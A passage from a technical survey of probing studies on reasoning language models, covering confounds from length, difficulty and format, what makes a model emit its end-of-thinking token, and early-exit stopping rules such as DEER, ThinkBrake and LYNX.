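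Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same states, using the rollout success rates of the failed traces instead of their final results. Given one lost (irretrievably wrong) and one recoverable trace from the larger model, the original probe scored the lost one higher 76% of the time and the second probe only 40% of the time. This reversal is not very surprising, because a recoverable trace by definition has a higher success rate at the end, and the second probe learned to predict that rate. The two probes also differed in other details of their training. The ranking depends on how the researchers trained the probe, so it can't be a simple fact about the model's confidence.

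A classifier was better at telling unsolvable problems from those lost at one step when it read transcoder activations instead of hidden states. Transcoder activations break the work of a feed-forward block into many sparse components. For the larger model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.72 with transcoder activations and 0.65 with hidden states, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline without hidden states. The transcoder input is 40 to 64 times as wide as the hidden states, and Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the width accounts for part of the improvement.

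### Finding the failing step

A probe that follows the reasoning should be able to find the step where it goes wrong. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that ignores the content of the trace and always picks a step a fixed fraction f of the way through:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

where L is the number of steps. With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. This works reasonably well because failing steps tend to come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through.

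For the 4-billion-parameter model, one probe was trained on the failing steps themselves and given the whole finished trace. It came within two steps of the failing step in 46.3% of 2,289 new traces, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the larger model, the only probe tested was trained on rollout rates. It located 43% of the failing steps, compared with 50% for the rule.

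These probes may still have detected something besides length. In about a third of the traces, only one of the two methods found the step, and averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setting. The labels are noisy because they come from so few rollouts, and a software error stored states from up to 512 tokens too early, so in about half the traces the state recorded for the last step belonged to an earlier one. A better probe might find the failing step, but so far there is little sign of one.

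The effect of a step's position in the trace can easily be mistaken for a response to an error. In the larger model, the correctness probe's score was 3.5 percentage points lower at the failing step than at the other steps of the same trace, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position. In the smaller model, the difference disappeared in this second comparison.

Monitoring a trace as the model writes it is even harder. In the invented trace, all the rollouts fail at both step 2 and step 4, and only the later steps show that the model recovers from only one of them.

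### Correcting for length

Length also distorts measures of the path that hidden states take. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, recorded the hidden state at a given layer every ten tokens and treated the results as points along a path. They define the directness of the path as

D = |h_T − h₀| / Σ |h_t − h_{t−1}|

which is the distance from start to finish divided by the distance travelled. A straight path has a directness of 1. If every step goes in a random direction, the distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so D is about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. A longer trace therefore looks less direct even if each step is of the same kind as before.

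Gjølbye and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families on 500 problems each in programming, maths and satisfiability. They estimated the difficulty of each problem from the success rates of 32 models. In programming, difficulty and directness had a median correlation of −0.73 in the reasoning models, as if harder problems sent them on more roundabout paths. To correct for length, they fitted

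D = a + b log N + residual

for each model and layer, where N is the number of tokens, and then correlated difficulty with the residual. The correlation changed sign.

| Problems | Reasoning models, corrected | Ordinary models, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Maths | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones remains clear only in programming. There it is already visible in the first 10% of the trace, and it remains when only correct or only incorrect solutions are compared. Linear probes on the models' states before thinking did not predict difficulty noticeably better for reasoning models than for ordinary ones, so the difference probably isn't just that reasoning models represent difficulty more clearly.

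The size of the effect that remains after correcting for length depends on the correction method. Replacing log N with 1/√N gave the models similar values, which correlated at 0.96 with the original ones. Taking logarithms of both directness and length gave values with almost no correlation to the originals (−0.003), and comparing traces within bands of similar length gave values that correlated negatively with them (−0.62). Gjølbye and colleagues report that reasoning and ordinary models still differ in programming under all four methods, though by varying amounts. The finding that raw directness is misleading is therefore much better supported than the figure of +0.41.

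### Removing the format

Regression can also remove too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states distinguish deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions of each type, with thinking turned off, and took each type from a different benchmark. A linear probe on the last prompt token identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy. Another probe also identified the benchmark with 100% accuracy, but the two sets of labels were equivalent because each type came from a single benchmark. The benchmarks differ in subject and wording, and one has two answer options while the others have four.

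Sahoo and colleagues then predicted each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction:

r = h − ĥ(benchmark, options, length)

A probe trained on what was left was about 33.5% accurate, which is chance level for three types. The paper concludes that format accounts for all of the original separation.

This conclusion goes too far. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so subtracting a benchmark's average also subtracts that type's average. Suppose some number in the hidden state averages 5 for deduction, 3 for induction and 1 for abduction. After the subtraction, all three averages are zero, which leaves almost no difference for a linear probe to detect. That would happen whether the original difference came from formatting or from reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may have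 removed genuine signal, and suggest trying a correction for only the number of options and the response length.

The experiment does show that perfect accuracy in this design was not evidence of separate kinds of reasoning. Other studies that take each category from a different dataset have the same problem. The remedy is to find different types of reasoning within one benchmark, so that there are no format differences to subtract.

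### Two answers to the same question

Difficulty can be controlled for in a similar way, by using a probe to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. A model will often produce both if it samples several answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) does this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. In the main task, the model is given some facts and rules and has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

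Kirin's linear probe averages the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that have not yet stated a conclusion. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. Prompt length and the number of rule applications needed reached 0.686 on their own, so the hidden states seem to contribute less than the first comparison suggests.

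Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new questions and added six facts about each question to the baseline. The baseline now had an AUROC of 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, but the margin of error on that gain just included zero. It excluded zero in 16 of 31 equally valid ways of splitting the data, so this test can't settle whether the hidden states add information to the baseline.

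The comparison was clearer between answers to the same question. Across 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline.

An invented example shows why this is stronger evidence. A model answers an easy question correctly nine times out of ten and a hard question correctly three times out of ten. A probe that has learned only to recognise the easy question scores every answer to it 1 and every answer to the hard question 0. Of the 96 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the probe ranks 63 correctly and 3 incorrectly, and 30 are ties. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.81. Within either question, however, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every answer the same score.

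Comparing answers to the same question also holds constant everything else about the question, such as its topic, its format and any features nobody thought to measure. Unlike a regression, the comparison doesn't require a formula for how difficulty affects the hidden states. But it can only use questions that received both right and wrong answers, which left Kirin with 43 questions for this test.

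The two answers can still differ in their text. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens chose the correct answer in 75% of the pairs, as often as the probe. Timing seems to explain part of the probe's success. Across all 237 pairs in the second set, the incorrect answer usually reached its conclusion first. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where it did, but in only 52% of the rest. The probe may therefore detect that the model is reaching an answer quickly, rather than whether its logic is sound.

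The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and in 57% of pairs on a related version of Ouro. Both results are compatible with chance, so the evidence for a signal within questions comes from one model and one kind of puzzle.

### Why the answer letter is harder to read

Linear probes can predict tool calls, refusals and correctness from a single position, but Boppana and colleagues' single-position probe could barely read DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer letter. One likely reason is that a linear probe applies the same weights to every question, while the letter's meaning changes from question to question. Calling a tool means much the same thing in every prompt, so a model can represent it in much the same direction each time. But the letter C may stand for Jupiter in one question and 1848 in the next. While reasoning about Jupiter, the model can represent the planet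 and look up its letter only when it has to write the answer. In that case, no single direction would represent C across questions.

The choice of position probably matters too. The successful probes read a comparable point in every trace, such as the last thinking token or the end of a passage that has just given an answer, rather than an arbitrary one. Subhnil and colleagues point out that reading one position at two layers can discard information that would predict the outcome. Pooling many positions avoids this, and even plain averaging can help. After only 48 tokens, the averaged states in Kirin's experiment contained information about which option was correct.

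Shortcuts such as difficulty, length and hesitation probably also make correctness easier to predict than the letter. They barely help predict whether the answer is B or C on an exam with well-mixed options, so a high score for predicting the letter is harder to attribute to difficulty or length. However, the probe could still be reading a letter that the trace has already mentioned.

These explanations fit the results, but they need a direct test. Researchers could train single-position probes only at points where the trace has just named an option, or train the probes to predict the content of the chosen option instead of its letter. If accuracy rose sharply in either case, the earlier failure would be due to the position or the label rather than to the model being undecided.

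### Controls for a probe study

Since the text determines the hidden states, an ideal reader of the text could always match a probe. A text baseline only tests whether an ordinary reader can get the same information without the model's own computation. The choice of reader can change the conclusion. On Kirin's first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies and 0.552 and 0.770 for two fine-tuned language models. The better language model dropped to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by its first answer instead of its last. A convincing study would try several readers and report what the hidden states add to the best one.

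The baseline should also include length, difficulty and format, and it must be combined with the hidden states in a way that lets the probe use these features. Kirin's earlier analyses compressed 24,576 hidden-state values together with a few surface features. The surface features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined probe could barely use them.

All the traces for a problem should be on the same side of the train-test split. When Subhnil and colleagues split by trace instead, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with the training data. This raised the smaller model's corrected difference between lost and recoverable failures from 3.7 points to 8.5, enough to pass their threshold.

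A probe can only be said to forecast the answer if the text it reads stops before the answer appears. Kirin's earlier tests stopped at the final-answer line, but 56% of the responses in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Researchers should choose the stopping point without looking at which answers were correct, and decide in advance how large a gain would count as evidence.

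Comparisons within a question control for difficulty and format, and comparisons between steps at similar positions control for position. Neither shows that the model uses what the probe reads. Showing that requires an intervention, with random directions as a control. Sahoo and colleagues ran such a test by steering their model from one type of reasoning towards another. Steering recovered the right answer in 40% of previously failed cases, compared with an average of 32% for random directions, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. The experiment had at most 15 test cases, too few to rule out a real effect.

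## What makes a model stop thinking

A reasoning model ends its thinking by generating the end-of-thinking token, which competes with every other token in the vocabulary at every position. Its probability at a given position is

P(end) = exp(z_end) / Σ exp(z_v)

where z_v is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter, so the token can win because its own logit rises or because the logits of alternatives such as "wait" fall.

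In a long trace, the probability of the end-of-thinking token has to stay extremely low at almost every position. If it were 0.1% at every position, the thinking would last 1,000 tokens on average, and fewer than one trace in 100 would reach 5,000. The decoding method also affects when thinking ends. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, thinking ends at the first position where the end-of-thinking token ranks first.

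It is unclear what raises the score of the token that ends thinking. The score might rise once the model has an answer, or the model might tend towards a certain length from early on, depending on the question or how the trace begins.

### Predicting the length from the question

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for a length tendency that exists before the thinking starts. They recorded the hidden state at the token that opens the thinking phase, and trained a linear probe to predict how many thinking tokens would follow. The training minimises

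Σ (actual length − predicted length)² + α Σ |w|

where the second term penalises large weights w, so the probe relies on only some of the numbers in the hidden state. On competition maths problems from the MATH dataset, the predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8 in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A correlation of 0.84, the figure they highlight, means that the probe accounts for about 70% of the variation in length.

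Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. But the problems in their study span five levels of difficulty, and harder problems require longer reasoning. A probe could therefore predict the length from a hidden state that represented only difficulty, even if the model had planned nothing.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection after probing for length on 12 tasks. In one task, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. It counts through the sequence one digit at a time, so longer inputs produce longer traces. A probe can therefore predict the length of the trace from the size of the problem.

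### Steering the length

To find a direction associated with thinking length, Sheng and colleagues took the average hidden state at each difficulty level from 2 to 5 and subtracted the average for level 1, the easiest. The four vectors point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of around 0.99. Subtracting the same average from all four creates some similarity, but it would be only 0.5 if the five averages were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions. The vectors also get longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra thinking tokens that harder problems take.

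Sheng and colleagues then averaged the four vectors into one and steered the models with it at different strengths λ. The table shows the number of thinking tokens and the accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions.

| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = 0 | λ = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 tokens, 6% | 6,998 tokens, 34% | 8,380 tokens, 40% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 tokens, 15% | 6,366 tokens, 51% | 5,137 tokens, 50% |
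| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 tokens, 17% | 5,881 tokens, 56% | 7,274 tokens, 54% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 tokens, 48% | 8,088 tokens, 61% | 9,863 tokens, 56% |

Negative steering shortened the thinking in every model. Positive steering lengthened it in all but the 14-billion-parameter model, where thinking became shorter. Guessing on these four-option questions would give 25% accuracy, so the very low accuracies in the first column suggest that many responses had no readable answer. At that strength, steering probably damages the distilled models' output as well as shortening it. Milder positive steering sometimes improved accuracy on maths problems. For example, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.4% to 55.0%.

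As in the tool-call experiments, the steering acted on the whole trace, so the results don't show that the hidden state before thinking begins determines how long the thinking lasts.

### The score of the end-of-thinking token

Sheng and colleagues also measured how steering changes the logit of the end-of-thinking token. Negative steering raised it and positive steering lowered it in both models they examined. The effect on this token was much larger than on randomly chosen tokens or on the token that ends the whole response.

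This fits the changes in length, but any natural change in length has to involve this token's probability at some point. The steering might act on the token's score directly, or it might change the text first. For example, it might make the model check its work less, so that the trace looks finished earlier and the score rises sooner.

To test whether the token's logit alone could explain the effect, Sheng and colleagues multiplied it by a constant. Doubling it barely changed the length of the thinking in four of the five models. In the fifth, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it cut the thinking from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the answer phase grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92% to 56%. Multiplying the logit by 0.8 reduced accuracy to almost zero in all five models, and in three of them the thinking ran nearly to the 16,384-token limit. They conclude that the change in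 the logit results from planning rather than causing it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because multiplying the logit is a poor imitation of steering. Multiplication moves positive and negative logits in opposite directions. For example, a factor of 0.8 lowers a logit of 30 to 24 but raises a logit of −5 to −4. Adding a constant to the logit would be a fairer test.

The result for the 7-billion-parameter model shows that an end-of-thinking token does not always end the reasoning. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) reports the same problem when software inserts the token early. The model often keeps reasoning in the answer phase and then generates a second end-of-thinking token.

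### The first word of the trace

In one of Sheng and colleagues' examples, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B computes 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. Without steering, the trace begins with "Okay", reaches −50 by several methods and takes 2,253 tokens. With steering towards shorter thinking, it begins with "First", groups the numbers into pairs and reaches −50 directly. Steering changed the opening word and everything after it, and other experiments show that the opening word alone can affect the trace's length.

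*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu et al., 2025) compared the 100 shortest and 100 longest responses of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to MATH-500 problems. The shortest typically began with "To" or "First", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the trace to begin with "To" reduced average token use on four benchmarks by a factor of 5.4 for this model and 3.3 for the 32-billion-parameter version, but the models kept only 60% and 68% of their original accuracy.

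The simplest explanation is that the opening word leads to a different kind of text, which turns out longer or shorter. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, tested whether this fully explains the difference in length. They took the first 200 tokens of traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced only the first token, and had the model continue from the edited text.

On GSM8K's school-level word problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continued an unedited trace for another 1,461 tokens on average. When the first token was changed to "To" and the next 199 were kept, it continued for only 419, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%.

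When Liu and colleagues made the reverse replacement, putting "Okay" in place of "To" or "First", the remaining length rose from 48 tokens to 510. This comparison covers only the 165 questions on which the short traces reached 200 tokens. The original replacement can leave an awkward sentence, which might disrupt the model enough to cut the trace short. But disruption alone would not explain why traces became shorter or longer in line with the usual length for each word.

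The effect varies with the task and weakens somewhat as the shared text gets longer. On GSM8K, switching to "To" cut the remaining length by 83% when 49 tokens were held fixed and by 71% when 199 were. On MATH-500, the same model's remaining length fell by 41%, from 3,343 tokens to 1,968. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the three models in the study shortened their remaining thinking by only 5% to 13%.

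One word can still matter 200 tokens later because every later position can attend to it. To find where this happens, Liu and colleagues placed the same text after "First" and after "Okay" and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities at each position. The 10% of positions with the largest divergence accounted for 69% to 82% of the total. These positions also tended to attend more to the first token.

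Liu and colleagues then blocked attention to the first token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. This shrank the gap in length between traces beginning with "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96% across the three models and two sets of maths problems. It affected between 0.6% and 23% of positions, yet it reduced the gap more than blocking attention at every third position did. Much of the first token's effect on length therefore comes through the sensitive positions. The rest may come through the other tokens, since their hidden states also depend on the opening word even when the text is the same.

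In another experiment, the trace began with "First", but at the sensitive positions the software sampled from the probabilities the model would have had if it had begun with "Okay". This made the traces 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. The result is less surprising given that Liu and colleagues had picked the positions where the two sets of probabilities differed most. They can't yet separate the positions that affect the length from those that only affect the wording, so it is unclear how often the probability of the end-of-thinking token itself changes.

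### Progress through the trace

If a length tendency persists during the thinking, hidden states might show how much of the trace remains. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) divided maths traces into ten equal parts and trained linear probes on the hidden states of three models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, to predict which part each token came from. The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The best probe was off by 1.1 parts on average.

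On traces of more than 16,000 tokens, which the training data excluded, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%. We would expect this if the probes rely partly on how many tokens the model has already written. Token 4,500 is close to the end of a 5,000-token trace but less than a quarter of the way through a 20,000-token one, so a probe trained on shorter traces would overestimate the progress of long ones. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that their labels partly reflect position and expected length.

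Position in the trace doesn't seem to be the only clue to how far a model has progressed. Among models fine-tuned to write progress estimates into the trace, the best one's estimates on maths problems were off by 16 percentage points on average, which was more accurate than estimates based on position and typical length.

There is also a limit to how accurate any estimate can be. If a model has written k tokens and a sampled continuation adds n more before the thinking ends, its progress was

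progress = k / (k + n)

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues sampled several continuations from the same partial traces and found that the share of the trace already completed varied between continuations, though least for the largest model. For example, a trace at 3,000 tokens would be 75% complete if it continued for another 1,000 tokens, but 33% complete if it continued for another 6,000. The length is therefore not fully settled partway through a trace, let alone before it starts. An early tendency can make some lengths more likely, but later token choices still affect the length.

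### How the token's rank changes

*SyncThink* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracked the end-of-thinking token more directly, by ranking its logit against the rest of the vocabulary at every position in distilled models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with greedy decoding. While the model restates the problem, the token drops below 10,000th place. It rises to about 1,000th as the model finds an approach, then fluctuates between about 100th and 1,000th for much of the reasoning. Near the end, it climbs steadily to first place.

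Greedy decoding guarantees that the end-of-thinking token is the most probable token when the model stops, so the gradual rise beforehand is more informative. Something in the trace makes stopping more probable for a while before the model stops. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model that thinks in vectors instead of words. In preliminary checks, the similarity between these vectors and the embedding of the boundary token usually stayed below 0.2, then rose sharply as the model approached its answer.

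Li and colleagues interpret the fluctuations in the middle as completed sub-steps followed by new checks. Punctuation probably explains some of them, because a closing tag is more natural after a full sentence than partway through an equation. Comparing the tag's rank only at the ends of sentences would remove this effect.

Li and colleagues also cut traces short on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy levelled off once the model had written about 60% of its usual trace, although the end-of-thinking token still ranked around 1,000th among candidates for the next token. They call this delay "cognitive lag" and use the token's rank to decide when to stop a model early.

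The plateau is weak evidence that the models had worked out their answers by then. On these tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.2% with no thinking and 65.9% with its full thinking, so its average accuracy had little room to rise. The delay is easier to establish by finding where the answer first appears in individual traces.

### Having an answer or tending towards a length

Reaching an answer is not enough to make a model stop thinking. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines three models on MATH-500. In more than half of the samples, the model wrote further steps after first reaching the correct answer. In one sample, it reached the answer within 500 tokens and continued for another 452. Scalena and colleagues similarly found that Gemma often commits to an answer in the first quarter of its thinking.

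In a more careful version of the answer account, a model stops once it has checked its answer enough. This would explain the extra steps and why harder problems tend to produce longer traces. But the first-token experiment is hard to explain this way unless the opening word also changes how much checking is enough. The problem and the next 199 tokens were the same in both conditions, so the model had made the same written progress towards an answer.

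Other evidence does connect stopping with finding the answer. On the digit-counting task, Xu and colleagues probed a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on their tasks. The probe's accuracy in predicting the answer stayed close to chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. The thinking ended soon afterwards. This model's traces were about a tenth as long as those of Qwen3. A model that rarely rechecks its work can stop almost as soon as it finds the answer.

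Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary reasoning models also know when to stop, but that the usual way of sampling hides it. Their search method develops several partial traces at once and keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token:

Φ = (1/k) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

where k is the number of tokens so far. On the traces this search kept, the end-of-thinking token tended to rank first as soon as it appeared among the candidates. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 problems, the search reduced thinking from 3,126 tokens to 2,213 and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. The comparison is between different traces, however. The search may have found better solutions that were also shorter, so the gain doesn't show that the model would have known to stop sooner on its original traces.

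The strongest evidence that a model tends toward a certain length of thinking comes from the opening word, because Liu and colleagues changed only that word in the text. Predictions of length from the question are weaker evidence, since the question's difficulty could produce them even if the model had no plan for how long to think. Training that rewards shorter responses can also change how long a model typically thinks, which suggests that some of the length is a learned habit.

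The two accounts fit together if we divide a trace into the tokens needed to reach an answer and the tokens written after it. Difficulty would mainly affect the length of the first part, and habit the length of the second. This fits the results on GSM8K, where changing the opening word removed most of the remaining thinking but lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. It fits Lin and colleagues' harder benchmarks less well. The two models lost 40% and 32% of their accuracy there when the trace was forced to begin with "To", so the change must also have removed reasoning that they needed.

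Researchers could separate the influence of the answer from that of the opening word by giving a model the same correct solution after different opening words and recording the probability of the end-of-thinking token right after the solution. The probability would rise by about the same amount each time if only the answer mattered, but it would rise more in traces that open with "First" than in those that open with "Okay" if the opening word also mattered.

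Most of these findings come from small distilled models. Liu and colleagues studied only distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues studied only distilled models of up to 14 billion. These models may have learned from R1's text which opening words go with long and short traces. However, QwQ-32B, which was not distilled from R1, did respond to Sheng and colleagues' steering, so at least that effect is not limited to models that imitate R1. The opening word also can't explain differences in length for a model that always begins the same way, as Olmo-3-7B-Think seems to have done in the refusal experiments.

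## Stopping the thinking early

An early-exit method monitors a trace as the model writes it and ends the thinking phase before the model would. Researchers design these methods to save computation, but each one also tests whether the rest of the trace is unnecessary. If it is, a model stopped at that point should answer as well as one that finishes thinking. The method has to choose the stopping point from the trace so far, whereas researchers find the commitment point in hindsight.

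Stopping every trace at the same point works badly. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) cut traces after 20% of their steps. On MATH-500, the model still solved 60.8% of the problems it had solved with full thinking. On GPQA, the figure was only 35.1%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Most methods therefore set the stopping point separately for each trace.

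### Four stopping rules

DEER, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, acts when the model writes "Wait". The software replaces that word with a request for the final answer, and the model writes a short trial answer. The software then takes the highest next-token probability at each position of the trial answer and combines them:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the confidence is above 0.95, the software ends the thinking and the model writes its answer. Otherwise the software deletes the trial answer and the model continues the trace. For example, a three-token trial answer with token probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 has a confidence of about 0.956, so the thinking ends. If the last probability were 0.80, the confidence would be about 0.92 and the thinking would continue.

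Some models are also confident in wrong trial answers. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) discusses this problem in the Qwen3 models. For these models, DEER also requires the model to generate the end-of-thinking token right after the trial answer. On MATH-500, this requirement alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence score alone.

DynaSoR ends the thinking when trial answers agree, rather than when the model is confident in one. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) presents it as part of a system that divides computing resources among requests according to how certain the model seems about each. In the version that Yang and colleagues compare with DEER, the software requests a trial answer at fixed intervals and ends the thinking when three in a row agree. With an interval of 256 tokens, trial answers of 41, 33, 33 and 33 would end the thinking at token 1,024.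 Three answers of 41 would end it at token 768, even if 41 was wrong and the model was about to find the mistake.

Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, do without trial answers. At the end of each sentence, their rule compares the end-of-thinking token with the most probable alternative:

margin = log [P(best other token) / P(end)]

The software ends the thinking if the margin is at most τ. For most models τ is 0.1, so the end-of-thinking token has to be at least 90% as probable as its strongest competitor. If the competitor has a probability of 0.40, the end-of-thinking token needs about 0.36. Using the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio did much worse on hard problems. When a model is unsure what to write next, both probabilities may be low, say 0.05 for the competitor and 0.001 for the end-of-thinking token. Their difference is then small, although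 the model is 50 times as likely to continue with the competitor as to stop.

If the software always picks the most probable token, this rule is equivalent to adding a small constant to the logit of the end-of-thinking token at the end of each sentence. This is a fairer test of the logit's influence than the multiplication that Sheng and colleagues tried, and it shortened the thinking on maths and science questions by an average of 8% to 30%, depending on the model. Li and colleagues, who tracked the token's rank during the trace, built a stopping rule from that rank. Their rule cut the average output from 2,141 tokens to 656, with accuracy of 62.0% compared with 61.2% for full thinking. However, the required rank becomes easier to reach as the trace gets longer, so the rule partly acts as a limit on length.

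The fourth rule uses a probe. Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025), in *LYNX*, read the hidden states at three layers whenever the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To train the probe, they cut traces at these cue words, forced an answer and recorded whether it was correct. They then used a separate set of problems to calibrate how high the probe's score must be before the software stops the model. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, and the software stops only if the calibration rules out "not safe to stop" at that level. (The formulas printed in the paper would make a higher confidence level stop the model sooner, but the worked example and the results show the opposite.)

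In that example, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. The model writes "Hmm" before it has calculated anything, and the probe's score is 0.84, too low for the software to stop the model. The next cue word comes just after the trace has reached 3. The score is now close to 1, and the software stops the model after 258 tokens. Without the probe, the model writes 1,105 tokens and gives the same answer.

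The calibration, which Akgül and colleagues describe as a statistical guarantee on wrong exits, limits how often the rule goes wrong per cue word, and a long trace contains many cue words. If a trace passes 20 cue words at which stopping would be unsafe, and the rule has an independent 5% chance of stopping at each, the chance of at least one wrong stop is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The guarantee also assumes that new problems resemble the calibration problems. On the much harder AIME 2024, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.3% at the 95% confidence level and to 50.0% at the 80% level. These are drops of two and six problems out of 30.

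### Savings and accuracy

In tests on 11 models, DEER shortened the output by 19% to 80% on average and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 5.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to stopping models before they abandon a correct answer. Some of the gain probably arose because full traces hit the token limit before they were finished. In their tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 23.7% on GPQA-Diamond with full thinking, slightly worse than guessing, and 31.3% with DEER. In tests by Akgül and colleagues, full responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME 2024 averaged 13,427 tokens with a thinking limit of 13,000, so most of its traces probably hit the limit. Stopping early helps in such cases even if further thinking would not have led the model away from a correct answer.

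Independent tests of DEER are less favourable. Song and colleagues ran three of the rules on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which is very accurate when it thinks in full. The table shows the model's accuracy on GSM8K, on AIME 2025 and on average over six sets of maths and science questions.

| Rule | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of six sets | Thinking tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 95.1% | 76.2% | 83.7% | – |
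| DEER | 95.1% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 22% |
| DynaSoR | 95.2% | 53.3% | 76.0% | 33% |
| ThinkBrake | 94.8% | 62.8% | 79.7% | 27% |

The paper reports an average saving of 23% for DynaSoR, but its six figures average 33%. Stopping early barely reduced accuracy on school-level problems, but on AIME all three rules lowered it by at least 13 percentage points, so some of the text they removed must have been useful. Song and colleagues argue that ThinkBrake doesn't stop too soon, because on average it stops later than the best point chosen in hindsight. But that average could still include traces that the rule cut too early, and the hindsight point may be one where the model happened to guess correctly.

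The probe studies discussed earlier also tested early exit. The table compares their savings with those of LYNX.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH | 24% | Almost unchanged |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | About 80% | Similar |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | About 30% | Similar |
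| Scalena and colleagues | Several open models | Maths, science and logic | Up to 55% | Roughly kept |
| Akgül and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 36% | 68.0% → 76.2% |
| Akgül and colleagues | QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 22% | 91.0% → 90.8% |
| Akgül and colleagues | QwQ-32B | CommonsenseQA | 61% | 84.6% → 84.4% |

Boppana and colleagues' web page gives savings of 68% on MMLU-Redux and 33% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly different from the figures in their paper. In both, the model needed far less of its trace on questions that mainly test recall. The *LYNX* improvement in the fifth row is 8.2 percentage points. The paper's abstract describes it as 12 points, but 12% is the relative increase.

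Zhang and colleagues' probe predicts whether an intermediate answer is correct, so using it could in principle stop a model before it abandons a right answer. Boppana and colleagues predict the answer the model will eventually give, right or wrong, so stopping early based on their prediction should keep accuracy about the same.

### The best achievable trade-off

To find out how much better a stopping rule could do, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, collected 92,448 traces from six open models on 963 maths, science and programming questions. They divided each trace into steps of roughly 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers after every step. If P(k) is the share of correct answers after step k, they define the best stopping point as

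k* = min {k : P(k) = max of P(j) over all j}

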